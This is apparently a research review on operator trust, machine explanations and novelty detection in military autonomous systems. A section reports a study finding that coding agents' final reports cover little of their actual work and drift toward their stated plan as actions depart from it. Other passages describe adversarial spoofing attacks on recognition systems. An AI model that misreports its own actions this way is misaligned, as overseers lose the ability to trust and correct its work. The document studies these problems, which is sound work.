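People's stated trust in AI is a poor predictor of what they will do. The West Point cadets and the civilians reported almost the same trust, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians changed their answers after advice in 23 percent of rounds and the cadets in 14 percent. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow its wrong advice.

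Scielzo and Lin found a closer link between trust and compliance when they asked about trust after each mission. Participants who reported more trust at that point tended to have followed more recommendations. The correlation was 0.48, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in compliance. Trust ratings given during the mission had no significant relationship with compliance.

Operators' stated trust differs from their behavior partly because they compare the machine's ability with their own. Someone who moderately trusts an adviser will ignore it when confident of the answer and follow it when guessing. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did well during practice were less likely to change their answers later. A skilled pilot may therefore override an agent more often than a novice, even if both rate it equally trustworthy on a questionnaire.

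Workload can make operators rely on a system regardless of whether they trust it. Search's pilot has time for only one command every five minutes, so he has to let the aircraft carry on whether or not he trusts it. An observer who counted overrides would conclude that he trusted it completely. Orders have a similar effect. Lushenko notes that officers may have to adopt a system because their superiors have chosen it, and Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, overreliance is the organisation's mistake, and better training for individual operators would not correct it.

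ANU (2026), an announcement of a talk by Lushenko at the Australian National University, describes a "trust paradox" in which people endorse AI systems despite limited trust because they see advantages and expect humans to supervise. This expectation could be dangerous if everyone shares it. A commander may accept a doubtful system because an operator is watching it, while the operator assumes the commander would not have sent it unless it was safe.

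### Would operators accept a helpful surprise?

No published study appears to have shown military operators an unscripted action that was better than they expected and recorded whether they let it continue. The fighter pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials faced surprising tactics, but as an opponent who could not override them. Search describes overriding one bad turn. In the experiment by Lyons and colleagues, pilots had to watch for errors and report unusual behaviour. If unusual behaviour is always an error in such experiments, pilots cannot show that they can recognise a good surprise.

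A useful test would include both helpful surprises and faults, and record what share of each the operators stopped. Counting overrides is not enough, because an operator who stops nine surprises out of ten may have correctly identified nine faults or may be stopping almost everything. A single trust rating cannot distinguish these operators either.

The closest existing evidence is how West Point cadets responded when an AI's correct advice contradicted their first answer. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, the AI corrected a mistake in about 60 of the 516 trials, and the cadets accepted roughly half of those corrections. It contradicted a right answer in about 200 trials, and they accepted the wrong advice in 20 of them. Time pressure probably made their first answers less accurate than during practice, in which case they accepted less than half of the corrections.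 These rough estimates suggest that the cadets could tell good advice from bad to some extent but still rejected much of the good advice.

This result may not carry over to the patrol aircraft, because doing nothing has the opposite effect there. Cadets who hesitated kept their own answers, so hesitation looked like distrust of the machine. An operator who hesitates after the aircraft has begun to turn lets the machine continue. The same reluctance to act could make people appear to distrust AI in the laboratory and rely on it too much in flight.

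## Whether explanations make unexpected behaviour acceptable

An operator who sees a patrol aircraft turn early might let it continue if it gave a reason. Joseph Lyons is an Air Force researcher who tested fighter pilots with one faulty aircraft among four. In Stars and Stripes' *Air Force lab wants to find out*, he predicts that machines will frequently do unexpected things as the military fields more autonomy, and asks how they will "come back and explain" them. Experiments with robots suggest that a good reason usually preserves people's trust. It is harder to say whether it should, because a faulty machine can also give a plausible reason.

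### A robot that leaves its planned route

Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023), in *Explanations and trust*, showed 148 people online videos of a search-and-rescue robot. The robot followed its planned path in the first video and left it in the second. After each search, the robot and its human partner had a debriefing, and the researchers compared four kinds of explanation in the second debriefing. Viewers rated how much they trusted the robot, as well as its ability, benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity (whether it acts on acceptable principles).

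All of these ratings fell after the robot left its path. They fell least when the robot explained why it had left by citing something it had noticed in its surroundings. Most research on repairing trust is about apologies, but an apology makes little sense here, since leaving the path may have been the right thing to do.

Viewers also held the robot more responsible after it deviated, and its human partner less. This shift hardly matters in a search for survivors, but it matters with a weapon, because no court can punish one. An operator who shares the viewers' intuition may feel less obliged to stop an unscripted action, even when the operator is the only person who can.

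These viewers only watched, but in a study from the Netherlands, *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly university students, took part in a simulated military mission. They followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to reach a supply drop on time. The researchers showed them a route over a bridge and told them that keeping to it was crucial because a helicopter pilot was relying on the plan. After one rehearsal, the real mission began, and the robot turned off the route towards a riverbed that the participants could not yet see.

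The robot's turn departed from a plan that the researchers had called crucial. For half of the participants, it turned in silence. The others, who had heard short updates all along, were told, "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." Just after the turn, they rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than the first group did. The groups' ratings had not clearly differed before the turn, which suggests that the one-sentence explanation helped people accept the change.

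The silent robot never spoke, so some of the difference could come from the voice. Kox and colleagues doubt this because the voice made no difference in the rehearsal, when the robot kept to its route. The rehearsal result also suggests that reasons matter mainly when something has surprised people. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) similarly reports that the more a robot's action surprised participants, the more likely they were to want an explanation. According to *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), people who see a failure want to know how to fix it, but after a surprise that is not a failure they want to understand how the robot perceives the situation.

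### Errors, choices and refusals

The patrol aircraft's diagonal path gives up clearance to gain coverage. An honest explanation would have to include this trade-off, and people seem to forgive trade-offs less easily than mistakes.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent 44 students on two simulated reconnaissance missions through areas with hidden explosives. A partner, either a virtual soldier or a virtual robot, led the way. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner blamed an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said that it had knowingly taken the quickest route because the team was losing time. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5:

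| Quality | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After hearing that the danger was deliberate, students thought the partner was less well-meaning than they had right after the explosion. It made no difference whether the partner was a soldier or a robot. Because every student heard an explanation, some of the recovery may be due to the passing of time, but time cannot account for the difference between the two explanations' effects.

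It is not clear that the students were right to forgive the partner. A sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next, yet the students rated the partner's ability higher after learning of this weakness. In written answers, some of them blamed only the sensor, not the partner. An operator cannot separate an aircraft from its sensor in this way, because the mission depends on both. A commander might, however, be able to change a preference for speed with an order.

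A manufacturer that wants people to trust its machines has a reason to describe their choices as technical faults. An experiment by Bai and Chen is consistent with this. After a robot departed from a person's instructions, blaming outside causes repaired trust most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least.

That result appears in the review of earlier work in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which also reports an experiment with a robot that declines a request. In the experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the players called the robot to a shared task, but it stayed away for 30 seconds because it was helping someone out of the building. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy", while the rest learned about the evacuation.

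Trust on a ten-point scale fell at once in both groups, from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it. The reason helped players forgive the refusal later but did little for their first reaction, and an operator with a minute to decide may act on that first reaction. A longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, gives weaker support for the later benefit. Scores fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 6.35 points without the reason and 5.79 with it, though Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant.

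### "Why this and not that?"

People who ask why a machine did something usually have an alternative in mind. For example, an operator may want to know why an aircraft took a diagonal route instead of following the edge, and does not need to be told that it had enough fuel. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents software that answers this narrower question.

The software works with agents whose goals, beliefs and preferences are laid out in a tree. In Winikoff's example, an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched that card has six parts, among them that the colleague was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it fetched its own card instead of someone else's, the software gives a contrastive answer, which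 leaves out the reasons that do not bear on that choice. Only two remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the contrastive answers stayed about the same length even as the full answers grew longer.

Winikoff then described a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to people online, and analysed 104 responses. Among people who read contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 among those who read full explanations. A third group read no explanation. Its medians, 3.33 for one machine and 3.5 for the other, did not differ significantly from those of either other group. In two of the six scenarios, this group was more confident that the machine had acted correctly than the group that read full explanations.

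This seems to contradict the Dutch result, in which giving a reason clearly worked better than giving none. Most likely, Winikoff's participants had less need of a reason because they had no agreed plan for the machine to break. Length was not the only problem. In *REX* (2024), robots devised their own workarounds for conflicts with a user's request. When the robot named only the type of conflict, participants in 45.8 percent of responses called the explanation insufficient for them to fully accept what it had done. When it gave its reasoning in detail, 61 percent of participants called that reasoning essential background.

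An explanation's relevance depends on correctly guessing which action the person expected instead. In one scenario, Winikoff's software explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake to flip it, but participants may never have expected a toss. An operator could specify the expected action, but that takes time. The larger obstacle is that a neural network contains no tree of goals and preferences, so engineers cannot apply the method directly to a learned agent.

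### Before, during and after the action

An explanation given before the system acts does not distract its users during combat. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) told some supervisors what behaviour to expect from a robot, and measured how willing supervisors were to get on with their own task while it worked. The explanation helped to counteract the effect of seeing a new robot in an unknown environment. Search's agent manual would similarly prepare pilots, but it could not cover actions that nobody foresaw.

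Kox and colleagues report that Lyons, Hamdan and Vo propose two ways to fill the gap. The robot could ask permission before it departs from the plan, or people could agree in advance on when it may do so without asking. The second option suits combat better, because a jammed link or a busy pilot can leave a request unanswered.

An explanation given during the action has to fit into the time left. The message about the river, with the direction that followed it, is 18 words long and takes about seven seconds to say. In that time, the patrol aircraft covers about 1.6 of the 14 kilometres between its turn and the closed square, which is an acceptable delay if the operator is listening. The Dutch participants reported no extra workload from the updates and did a second task equally well with or without them, though that task was only counting barrels on a walk. Nayyar and colleagues (2020) warn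 that explanations could slow people down as they leave a dangerous building, and note that emergency workers learn to avoid conversation for this reason. A fighter pilot racing to an intercept might not take in the message.

A full explanation after landing comes too late to affect the operator's decision whether to override the system, but it can still change what crews expect on the next flight and help engineers find a fault. Because combat leaves little time for detail, most explanation is better given before take-off and after landing, with at most a sentence during the flight.

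### Wood's objection

The ICRC and the Pentagon both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood, who wants soldiers to act as handlers of opaque systems, doubts that explanations would help them much in action. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explainability mainly helps the engineers who design a system or look for the cause of a failure, whereas soldiers need to predict what the system will do.

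If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Engineers could list possible explanations beforehand, but the weapon may encounter targets from any angle and in any light, so the list would either be too long to use or leave out the case that arises. If someone is supervising, the explanations must be short enough to follow under fire, and a short explanation may omit the factor that the software got wrong.

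An explanation can also look right when the answer is absurd. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software analysed a photograph of a dog. It mapped the points that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky and, separately, those that counted as evidence for a flute, and the two maps were almost the same. A soldier who had learned to treat such maps as a justification would have accepted either one.

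Wood also worries that if a machine gives reasons, commanders may assume that any generally trained person can supervise it, and move people between systems that look alike but behave differently. Those people would then lose the familiarity that he thinks safe use depends on.

He is persuasive about routine operation. Soldiers who know that a missile mistakes tractors for tanks can keep it away from farms even if they don't know why. He also has a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can predict what an autonomous drone will do in an unexplored tunnel, which is that the same is true of a soldier, and it is enough to know how each would respond to what they might find.

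But an unscripted action is one the operator failed to predict. An operator who is familiar with the system may notice that something is odd without knowing the cause, and the right response depends on the cause. Wood's division between engineers and soldiers also leaves out the people who judge an attack afterwards. A court deciding whether an officer should have foreseen ten civilian deaths will want to know why the weapon fired.

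### When the machine writes its own account

In the Dutch and firefighting experiments, the researchers wrote the robot's messages. Winikoff's explanations came from the same tree of goals that determined the action. Neither method could produce a report of something the machine had not done. But an agent built on a language model generates both its plan and its report as text, and nothing guarantees that the report matches its actions.

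In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured the mismatch in agents that write code. Their data covered 5,851 sessions with real developers and 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a test. Each session left up to three records: the plan the agent stated, an automatic log of what it did, and its final report to the developer. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. Another language model, working from the report alone, could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

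The reports covered no more of the work in sessions that a human later had to correct, so a developer could not have used a thin report as a warning sign. This is more worrying than the low coverage, which is not alarming in itself because any summary leaves things out.

The researchers also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They reduced the steps in each record to six types, such as reading or writing, and calculated

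Rep = (steps the report shares with the plan − steps it shares with the log) / steps in the report,

counting only steps that appear in the same order in both records. If a report has five steps, of which four match the plan and three match the log, Rep is 0.2. A positive value means that the report is closer to what the agent said it would do than to what it did. Reports did not lean towards the plan in general, but they did so increasingly as the agent's actions departed from it.

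If the pattern holds for military agents, an operator would get the least reliable account when the system has departed from its script. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the data cover only coding agents and six types of action are a coarse measure. The results also do not show how often the reports were false. The researchers had a language model check individual claims against the log, but it agreed with a human on only 55 of 99, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts.

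Unlike a human witness, an aircraft has instruments that can record its track, speed and map version independently of the agent. Engineers could build the message to the operator from those records and leave the agent's account for the debriefing. The records would not show why the aircraft turned, but checking the agent's account against them would reveal factual errors.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

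Researchers often justify explanations by arguing that people will trust a robot more accurately if they understand how it makes decisions (e.g. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*). Sometimes that should mean trusting the robot less, but the Dutch river experiment shows how an explanation can prevent this drop in trust.

For half of the participants, the riverbed really was dry, and the team arrived two minutes early. For the others, it contained quicksand, and the mission failed. The robot's explanation, when it gave one, was the same in both cases, so it supported the robot's decision whether that decision was good or mistaken. Participants could tell which it was only from the outcome, which changed ratings by 1.6 points but came too late for the team to make up the lost time. At the end, the robot that had given a reason was still rated about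 0.8 points higher than the silent one, and this advantage was much the same after failure as after success.

Kox and colleagues accept that losing trust is a sensible response to poor performance, but count stable trust after the turn as a benefit of the explanation. In the failed mission, the people who lost trust in the silent robot judged it more accurately. Participants had to follow the robot, so the experiment could not measure how many would have refused.

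User satisfaction does not prove that an explanation is good. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong link between satisfaction with a robot's explanations and trust in the robot, whichever version of the explanation people received. People may be even less critical in real danger. *The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people first watched a robot demonstrate the way to an exit, which it failed to do in half of the cases. When the researchers then spread smoke and set off the fire alarm, people followed the robot even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In earlier virtual versions of the experiment, people had not followed a faulty robot.

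An explanation helps an operator to judge a surprise only if it is more common with good surprises than with faults:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × (share of faults with such an explanation / share of good surprises with it).

In the earlier example, 20 of 200 surprising turns are faults, a good turn gains 1 unit and a fault loses 20. An operator who stops every turn gains and loses nothing. If a plausible reason accompanies 90 percent of both the good turns and the faults, a turn with a reason is as likely to be a fault as one without. An operator who accepts every turn with a reason gains 162 units from good turns and loses 360 to faults, a net loss of 198.

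If the reason instead includes a fact the operator can check, such as the projected track, only 20 percent of the faults pass, as in the earlier example. The gain is still 162 and the loss falls to 80, which leaves a net gain of 82. The Dutch participants could not make such a check because they could not see the river when they were told about it. A pilot who has a map but no time to look at it cannot check the reason either, and would do better to stop every surprising turn than to accept those with a convincing reason.

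## New threats, and whether a system knows its limits

A pilot who has no time to check a machine's reasons could still use a reliable warning that conditions have moved outside the machine's training. The warning would be most valuable against a new threat. Rules written before the threat was known fail against it, so improvisation is more useful than usual, but a learned agent improvises from training that contains little or nothing about the threat.

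New threats are common in war. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian missiles and guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find, and the missile crews unexpectedly controlled their radar emissions. The allies had to work out responses during the campaign.

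The same researchers, several of them at a US Navy laboratory, describe a simulated mission called Scenario Zero, in which an AI agent flies a fighter that must destroy an ammunition store while evading surface-to-air missiles. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays the same. When the range increases, the missiles shoot the jet down. The agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles also destroy.

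An operator would see nothing unscripted in this, because the agent's fault is repeating a plan that has always worked instead of departing from it.

### When conditions no longer match the training

Distribution shift, the mismatch between training and use, can result from something as ordinary as a change in the weather. If engineers train a robot's camera in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range, the software might misinterpret the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

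Let x stand for what the sensors report and y for the correct response. The training examples follow a pattern that has two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x).

Here p(x) is how often each sensor picture occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each response is to be correct, given that picture. Fog changes p(x), because the camera produces images that were rare or absent in training. A longer missile range changes p(y | x). If the range grows from 50 to 55 kilometres, a launcher 52 kilometres away looks the same as before, but the correct response is now to turn away. Software can in principle detect the fog by comparing new images with those from training, but it cannot detect the longer range this way because the picture has not changed.

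*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for UNIDIR, argues that armies cannot expect a system to perform in war exactly as it did in tests, because battlefields are too harsh, varied and hostile to supply the data it needs. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as incomplete, low-quality or false data, and data that differ from those used in development. Some failures are basic. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but it marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

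An enemy can also cause the mismatch on purpose by feeding a system false data, which is known as spoofing. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and software identified it as an iPod. A robot clearing a street of explosives might likewise miss a bomb labelled "soccer ball". *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes a DARPA research programme on deliberate deception, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception.

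An enemy can also attack without false data, by searching for a legitimate move that the system handles badly. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, cite "cyclic" attacks on neural networks that play Go. The networks have too little experience of these attacks to adapt quickly. Holder and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to anticipate, because adversaries can use AI to look for weaknesses in other AI.

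### Failures that are certain but unspecified

Holland Michel's title refers to failures that are bound to happen but that nobody can describe in advance. Popular Science gives two examples. If tests show that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and never did so in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over.

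In a press release from UNIDIR (2021), Holland Michel calls autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" seems too strong, because the Patriot followed written rules and its owners still did not foresee how it would fail in Iraq. The argument also includes no failure rates, so it cannot show whether a particular system is too dangerous to use.

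In Scherer's case of the mistaken sniper nest, the officers could escape legal blame because they had no reason to expect the error. But Spazian and colleagues point out that everyone knows all autonomous systems fail, and this may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. If so, an officer who could not have predicted the particular failure might still be held responsible for leaving so many people exposed to it.

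### What DARPA found when it hid the changes

DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty*, or SAIL-ON, describes a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 to study new situations, from changing weather to unfamiliar terrain. Ten teams built agents and six built tests. In earlier research, an agent's designers had often chosen its tests too, so the changes in those tests did not really surprise anyone. DARPA therefore hid the changes from the designers.

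In a typical trial, an agent does the same task many times, such as playing a game of Monopoly or Minecraft. At an unannounced point, the testers change something. They record whether the agent detects the change, how long that takes, whether it raised a false alarm earlier, and how well it performs afterwards. One of the performance measures is

NRP = performance of the new agent after the change / performance of an ordinary agent before it.

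If an ordinary agent wins 60 percent of its games before the change and the new agent wins 45 percent after it, the NRP is 0.75.

An independent evaluator tested one team's agent in Monopoly, with results that appear in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. Without any change, the agent won 76 percent. The table shows the share of changes it detected, followed by the share of games it won:

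| What changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new class of object | 40% / 71% | 47% / 65% | 48% / 29% |
| An attribute | 90% / 70% | 90% / 94% | 75% / 62% |
| A representation | 52% / 75% | 32% / 78% | 32% / 82% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were different skills. The agent detected nearly half of the hard new classes but won only 29 percent of those games, little more than the 25 percent that four equal players would each win. Its best competitor detected half as many and won 43 percent. When the hard changes were to representation, the agent missed two-thirds of them but still won more often than in the unchanged game.

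Holder and colleagues, who include a DARPA official, similarly concluded from the whole programme that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents did well because their methods did not rely on what had changed. Several teams also taught their agents to identify the type of change, but this did not significantly improve adaptation.

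Researchers found no clear way to measure beforehand how difficult a task would be. In one small example from Monopoly, the agent won far more games after "medium" attribute changes than after "easy" ones. Planners who judge by intuition which new threats an agent could handle may therefore overestimate it in some cases and underestimate it in others.

A later experiment used a detailed military simulator. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, had an agent direct aircraft against an enemy radar station defended by missiles. The simulators' own planning software failed completely when conditions changed. The researchers' agent was designed to recover, as follows:

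1. It plans the mission using a written model of the world, which includes the characteristics of enemy weapons.
2. After the battle, it measures the distance between the outcome that the model predicted and the outcome that occurred.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it concludes that more than ordinary noise is responsible.
4. It adjusts values in the model step by step until the predictions fit what happened, and uses the revised model to plan the next battle.

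This method can discover that a missile has a longer range, which comparing images could not. But the agent learns this only after losing a battle. Events in the military simulator happened continuously and at slightly irregular times, so the researchers compared only the final state of each battle. An air force would therefore lose a real aircraft before its agent learned anything. The agent can also change only the values that engineers have put in the model, so it could not discover that the enemy has a kind of weapon that the model doesn't include.

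### Crashes that designers did not foresee

Militaries seldom publish the failures of their autonomous systems, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, looks at cars instead. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four types:

| Type of crash | Share | Anticipated in design? |
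|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for nothing and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Mistake after an unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole or a flooded road | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake, such as a poor path around a bicycle | 7% | Yes |

Of the crashes, 83 percent were of types that emerged only on real roads. Designers had presumably worked hardest on the dangers they knew about, so most of the remaining failures were ones they had missed. The figure therefore doesn't show that they foresaw only 17 percent of the dangers. The remaining failures are still the ones that matter to a commander, because a fielded system will have them.

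Rear-end crashes are the largest and least certain category, making up 50 of every 100 crashes involving self-driving cars. Some were probably ordinary accidents, since about 30 percent of crashes among human drivers also involve a car being struck from behind. At that rate, the self-driving cars' 50 other crashes would come with about 21 rear-end crashes, so imaginary obstacles may explain the remaining 29 or so.

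A crash in San Francisco in late 2023 shows how a normally sensible response can cause harm in a new situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car, which braked but hit her too. The car's accelerometers registered the collision, but the car failed to detect her underneath it and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the safe thing to do after most crashes. A military system that responds to problems with a fixed safe action can make the same kind of mistake.

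Cummings concludes that simulation alone will not uncover such failures and that governments should invest in physical test ranges. This follows from the crash data. But city streets revealed new failures because thousands of strangers did things that no engineer had planned, while a test range contains only what its staff put there. A range would therefore work better if the people who stage the surprises were independent of the designers, as in SAIL-ON. Cummings also argues that generative AI is unfit for weapons because it reasons poorly about space and mathematics, but her evidence comes partly from tests of GPT-4 and similar models, which developers have long since replaced.

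### Confidence scores and abstention

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each answer. A network that knows several labels computes a number z for each and turns the numbers into scores with the formula

score for label i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j).

If the labels are tank, lorry and tractor, with z equal to 6, 2 and 1, the score for "tank" is 0.98. The three scores must add up to 1 and there is no label for "none of these", so the network still gives an unfamiliar vehicle one of the three labels, perhaps with a high score.

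A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of 100 detections with a score of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. Operators can use the scores to judge how much to trust the system only if the scores are calibrated. If they are, engineers can also program the system to abstain when a score falls below a cut-off and refer the case to a person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone reports 1,000 enemy vehicles during a patrol. In familiar conditions its scores are well calibrated. Then the patrol moves to a town in fog, where the scores look the same but accuracy falls:

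| Score | Detections | Wrong in familiar conditions | Wrong in the foggy town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more (average 0.99) | 700 | 7 | 140 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 (average 0.90) | 200 | 20 | 70 |
| Below 0.80 (average 0.60) | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 67 | 260 |

In familiar conditions, a cut-off at 0.80 sends 100 cases to the operator. If the operator is right 90 percent of the time, 10 of these cases end in an error, compared with 40 if the machine had decided them. The machine makes another 27 errors on the cases it handles itself, so the total falls from 67 to 37. At 20 seconds each, the operator's checks take about 33 minutes.

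Raising the cut-off to 0.95 does not reduce the total number of errors. The machine then keeps 700 cases and gets 7 wrong, while the operator judges 300 and gets 30 wrong, so the total is still 37, and the work now takes 100 minutes. Handing over the 200 cases in the middle band gains nothing because the machine is already as accurate as the operator on them. If the operator were tired, or also flying a fighter, the stricter cut-off would be worse than the looser one.

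In the foggy town, the 0.80 cut-off still sends 100 cases to the operator. Even if the operator remains 90 percent accurate, the number of errors falls only from 260 to 220, because 210 of them have scores above the cut-off. The average score is still 93 percent and the operator's workload is unchanged, so the operator would see no sign in routine work that accuracy has dropped to 74 percent.

Checking some of the confident answers would reveal the shift. Suppose an analyst with a second sensor and enough time to judge every detection correctly examines 20 random detections from the top confidence band, and raises an alarm if two or more are wrong. The analyst would raise an alarm less than 2 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 93 percent of the time in the foggy town. Most procedures send people the doubtful cases, but a few of the confident ones are more useful for detecting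 distribution shift.

Neither method helps with vehicles that the drone never reported, since a missed object has no score. Abstention also requires someone to take over the case. Cummings notes that all self-driving car companies rely on remote human operators, whereas weapons can move too fast for people to oversee them.

If nobody is available, the system has to choose between acting and withdrawing. Chadwick and colleagues give an agent 1 point for destroying the target without losses, half a point for aborting safely and none for failing. An agent that maximises its score should therefore attack whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. A commander who considers losing the aircraft nine times as bad as destroying the target is good would want it to attack only when that chance is above 90 percent. A system's willingness to withdraw depends on values that people set before the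 mission.

### Novelty alarms and competency-aware machines

A novelty detector checks whether a situation resembles anything in its training data, rather than choosing the label that fits best. One type reduces each sensor picture to a short description and measures how far it lies from the descriptions of the training data. Chao and colleagues' agent instead compares outcomes with predictions.

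Both methods need a threshold, because every real situation differs slightly from every other. If an agent's model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 kilometres and one flies 51, that is technically a novelty, but Chadwick and colleagues would call it a nuisance. A sensitive alarm goes off too often. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 flights encounter an important change, and that the alarm detects 9 of them but also sounds on 5 percent of the other flights. With about 50 false alarms, only about 15 percent of all alarms would be correct. Pilots would probably switch the alarm off, as one F-16 pilot expected them to do with Auto GCAS after a single false fly-up.

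More ambitiously, DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme aimed to build learning systems that could assess their own competence and state the conditions under which that competence would change. Planer and Sierchio (2022) report results from the defence company BAE Systems in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*. They trained a neural network to estimate a simulated car's distance from obstacles, so that the car could avoid any within 8 metres. A simulator produced 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and they used half of the images for training.

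A second system then learned which conditions affected the network's performance. It also sorted the patterns of activity inside the network into groups, which the researchers call strategies. If the network responds to darkness with a strategy it normally uses in sunny weather, it is probably responding wrongly. This check is useful because it does not rely on the network's own confidence score.

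In the programme's second year, the system identified over 95 percent of the conditions that controlled performance and predicted the network's strategy correctly 90 percent of the time. Its performance forecasts were 99 percent accurate when it used its full description of the conditions, but 80 percent accurate when the researchers limited it to a high-level summary with only a few combinations of conditions. An operator with a minute to decide can probably use only the summary, and would therefore get the less accurate forecast.

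The developers produced these figures themselves, using a simulator. The second system also learned its conditions from the images used to train the network. It can report that darkness makes the network unreliable because those images included cases where the network failed in the dark. The results are a poor guide to what the second system would do in smoke or against a new form of camouflage if the images included neither.

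*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that an agent's confidence is not evidence of its competence. It compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do a job badly are very sure of themselves. An agent usually assesses itself using its model of the task, and if the model is wrong, the assessment will be wrong too. The remedy is to compare the agent's forecasts with its results. DARPA asked the teams in its programme to specify how they would validate their systems' competency reports on agents that did not use those reports to improve their performance.

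### The operating envelope and the reliability map

Operators can consult a system's operating envelope before the mission rather than rely entirely on what the system reports about itself. The envelope is the set of conditions and actions for which the system has been tested and officially approved. For the patrol aircraft, it might cover rectangular areas in daylight, with satellite navigation and no more than two other aircraft nearby. If a corner of the area closes, the area is no longer rectangular, so the operator knows at once that the aircraft is outside its envelope, whatever confidence the agent reports.

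But an envelope has only an inside and an outside. The "heatmap" in Search's proposed agent manual would also show how reliable the agent is on each task. With invented numbers, part of it might look like this:

| Task | Clear day | Fog | Jammed navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a rectangle | 2 failures in 5,000 | 9 in 1,000 | 12 in 300 |
| Stay inside an irregular area | 15 in 1,000 | 4 in 100 | Not tested |
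| Keep clear of other aircraft | 1 in 5,000 | 0 in 30 | Not tested |

The agent failed in 43 of 12,430 trials, so its maker could advertise a success rate of 99.7 percent. That rate comes mostly from easy tasks in good weather. In an irregular area in fog, the agent failed 4 percent of the time, more than ten times its overall failure rate.

Operators also need to see the number of trials. The system kept clear of other aircraft in all 30 fog trials, but that result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. If the map showed only colours, that square would be the greenest in the fog column. Untested squares should look different from bad ones, because a pilot can plan for a known failure rate of 4 percent but not for an unknown one.

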